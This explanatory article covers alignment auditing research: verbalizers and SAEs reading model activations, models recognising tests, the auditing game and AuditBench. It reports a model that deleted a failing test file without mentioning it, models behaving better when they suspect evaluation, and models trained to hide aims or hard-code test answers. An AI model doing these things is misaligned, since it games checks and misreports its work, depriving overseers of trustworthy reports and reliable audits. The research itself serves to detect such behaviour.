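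The verbalizer and the SAE sometimes gave different results. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. The model never wrote about grading, but the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader at about 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active in the SAE, but none for graders was. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

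The verbalizer's output may not show that the model was thinking about a grader, for two reasons. The task's instructions told the model that most of its reward would come from passing the tests, so its activations would carry information about grading even if it never reasoned about a grader. The verbalizer is also a language model and could have inferred the motive from what the activation contained, as a person might on learning that someone had deleted a failing test. Recurrence across tokens doesn't rule out either explanation. The researchers also did not test whether these apparent thoughts affected what the model did.

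### Models that recognise a test

An audit can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic removed tests that openly mentioned evaluation from its automated behavioural tests, then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. The model showed signs of recognising a test in 7.6% of turns, mostly without mentioning it in its written output, and another 9.4% were unclear. When a user in one test wanted to buy enriched uranium on a fictional dark-net market, the model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

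In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside Anthropic, the verbalizer found signs of unspoken recognition of a test only seven times. The signal evidently differs between tests and ordinary work, but the tests were also more dramatic, and Anthropic notes that high-stakes real conversations might have a higher rate than the coding sessions. According to noqta.tn (2026), an earlier audit of Claude Opus 4.6 similarly found such signs in 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. A second detector for Mythos Preview, which used the difference in means between prompts that state the situation is a test and prompts that don't, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

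To test whether this recognition changes behaviour, researchers suppressed it in an early version of Mythos Preview. They built three vectors from contrasting descriptions: an agent that recognises a test and one that doesn't, monitored and unmonitored outputs, and an agent that behaves differently when observed and one that doesn't. They subtracted each vector at every layer, at about a tenth of the typical length of an activation, because larger subtractions made the output strange. As a control, they did the same with vectors built from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

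Suppressing the vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These results could mean that the model is less safe in real use than in tests. They could also mean that the model recognises harmful requests partly by suspecting a test, so that suppressing the suspicion removes a safeguard that would also work on real users. Anthropic had raised both possibilities after similar results for Opus 4.6, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it shouldn't be hard to test which is right. One test would be to apply the same suppression to harmful requests so realistic that the model shows no sign of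 suspecting a test. If the model still became more cooperative, the vector would be affecting more than its recognition of tests.

Anthropic has continued such analyses on later models, and again monitored training transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless actions for its users, and that internal evidence indicates it is aware of the transgression at the time. A critical essay, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It also objects that most of the evaluators belong to the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This objection also applies to the Mythos Preview audit, in which Claude sorted the transcripts and a version of the audited model wrote the descriptions.

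### The auditing game

Researchers measure how well auditors do by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it, because nobody knows everything that an audit of a real model should find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They used synthetic documents to teach the model about 50 such biases, including a preference for answers that recommend films, then trained it further to act on them and hide this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim.

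Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training data search were key to success. This is good evidence that internal features can help an auditor, but Anthropic had also used this task to develop the agent, which may inflate the figures.

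The human auditors also had an unusual advantage, because their SAE had been trained on the documents describing the biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and a standard SAE. Questioning the model did not reveal its aim, but one of the 20 most active SAE features at the start of its replies was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film, adding needless decimal places or urging the user to vote. This feature was also active on the training documents about the biases.

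The researchers knew what they were looking for and are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't. In the original Llama, the feature is active mostly on chemistry terms and other technical text, so its usual label would have been a poor clue. A small follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, reports 43 features that separate replies in which a deceptive test model hides its aim from replies in which it confesses. Averaging the features over whole conversations, instead of over the model's replies alone, made the difference disappear.

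Verbalizers may be more useful to an auditor with no hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to agents investigating the model from the original game, and they found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, even without access to the training data. According to noqta.tn, they succeeded in only 12 to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for the baselines.

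### AuditBench

Testing with only one planted aim can't show which auditing tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

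The best tools were black-box, meaning they don't use activations. A second language model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent received all of the audited model's answers. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the audited model had to continue plain text outside the chat format, to 53.2% when it had to write the user's next message, and to 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of its reply.

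White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on only some models. Sheshadri and colleagues taught the models the behaviours through either documents that described them or example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a method that also penalised confessions. The table shows how much the five white-box tools changed the success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

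| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Imitation | +0.9 |
| Documents | Penalty for confessing | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Penalty for confessing | −3.8 |

The four changes almost cancel out, but much of the harm came from one tool, which steered the models towards honesty. It lowered the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads. The other four tools raised success by about 3 points on average. SAEs gave little benefit in any of the four groups. The most useful white-box tools were steering the models towards confession and using activation oracles, which are related to the verbalizer and answer questions about an activation.

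SAEs did help in some cases. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model's hidden behaviour was to write code that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE features correctly pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered the behaviour.

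These results differ from those of the auditing game partly because of who used the tools. A human team can follow a vague clue for days, whereas the AuditBench agent stopped after writing 25,000 tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence. How the model was trained also matters. The auditing game used a model trained partly on documents, and in AuditBench, white-box tools clearly helped only with the group of models trained on documents.

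The SAE tool in AuditBench also received less informative input than the Mythos Preview pipeline used by Anthropic's researchers. That pipeline read transcripts in which the misconduct had already happened, while the AuditBench tool read activations on 50 general questions, most of which would not have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. No white-box tool helped, for example, with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else.

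Black-box tools also have limits. In the replication of the auditing game, having the model write the user's next message revealed nothing once the model had learned to conceal its aim. In AuditBench, no tool, black-box or white-box, improved on chat by more than 2.1 points for models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and been penalised for confessing it.
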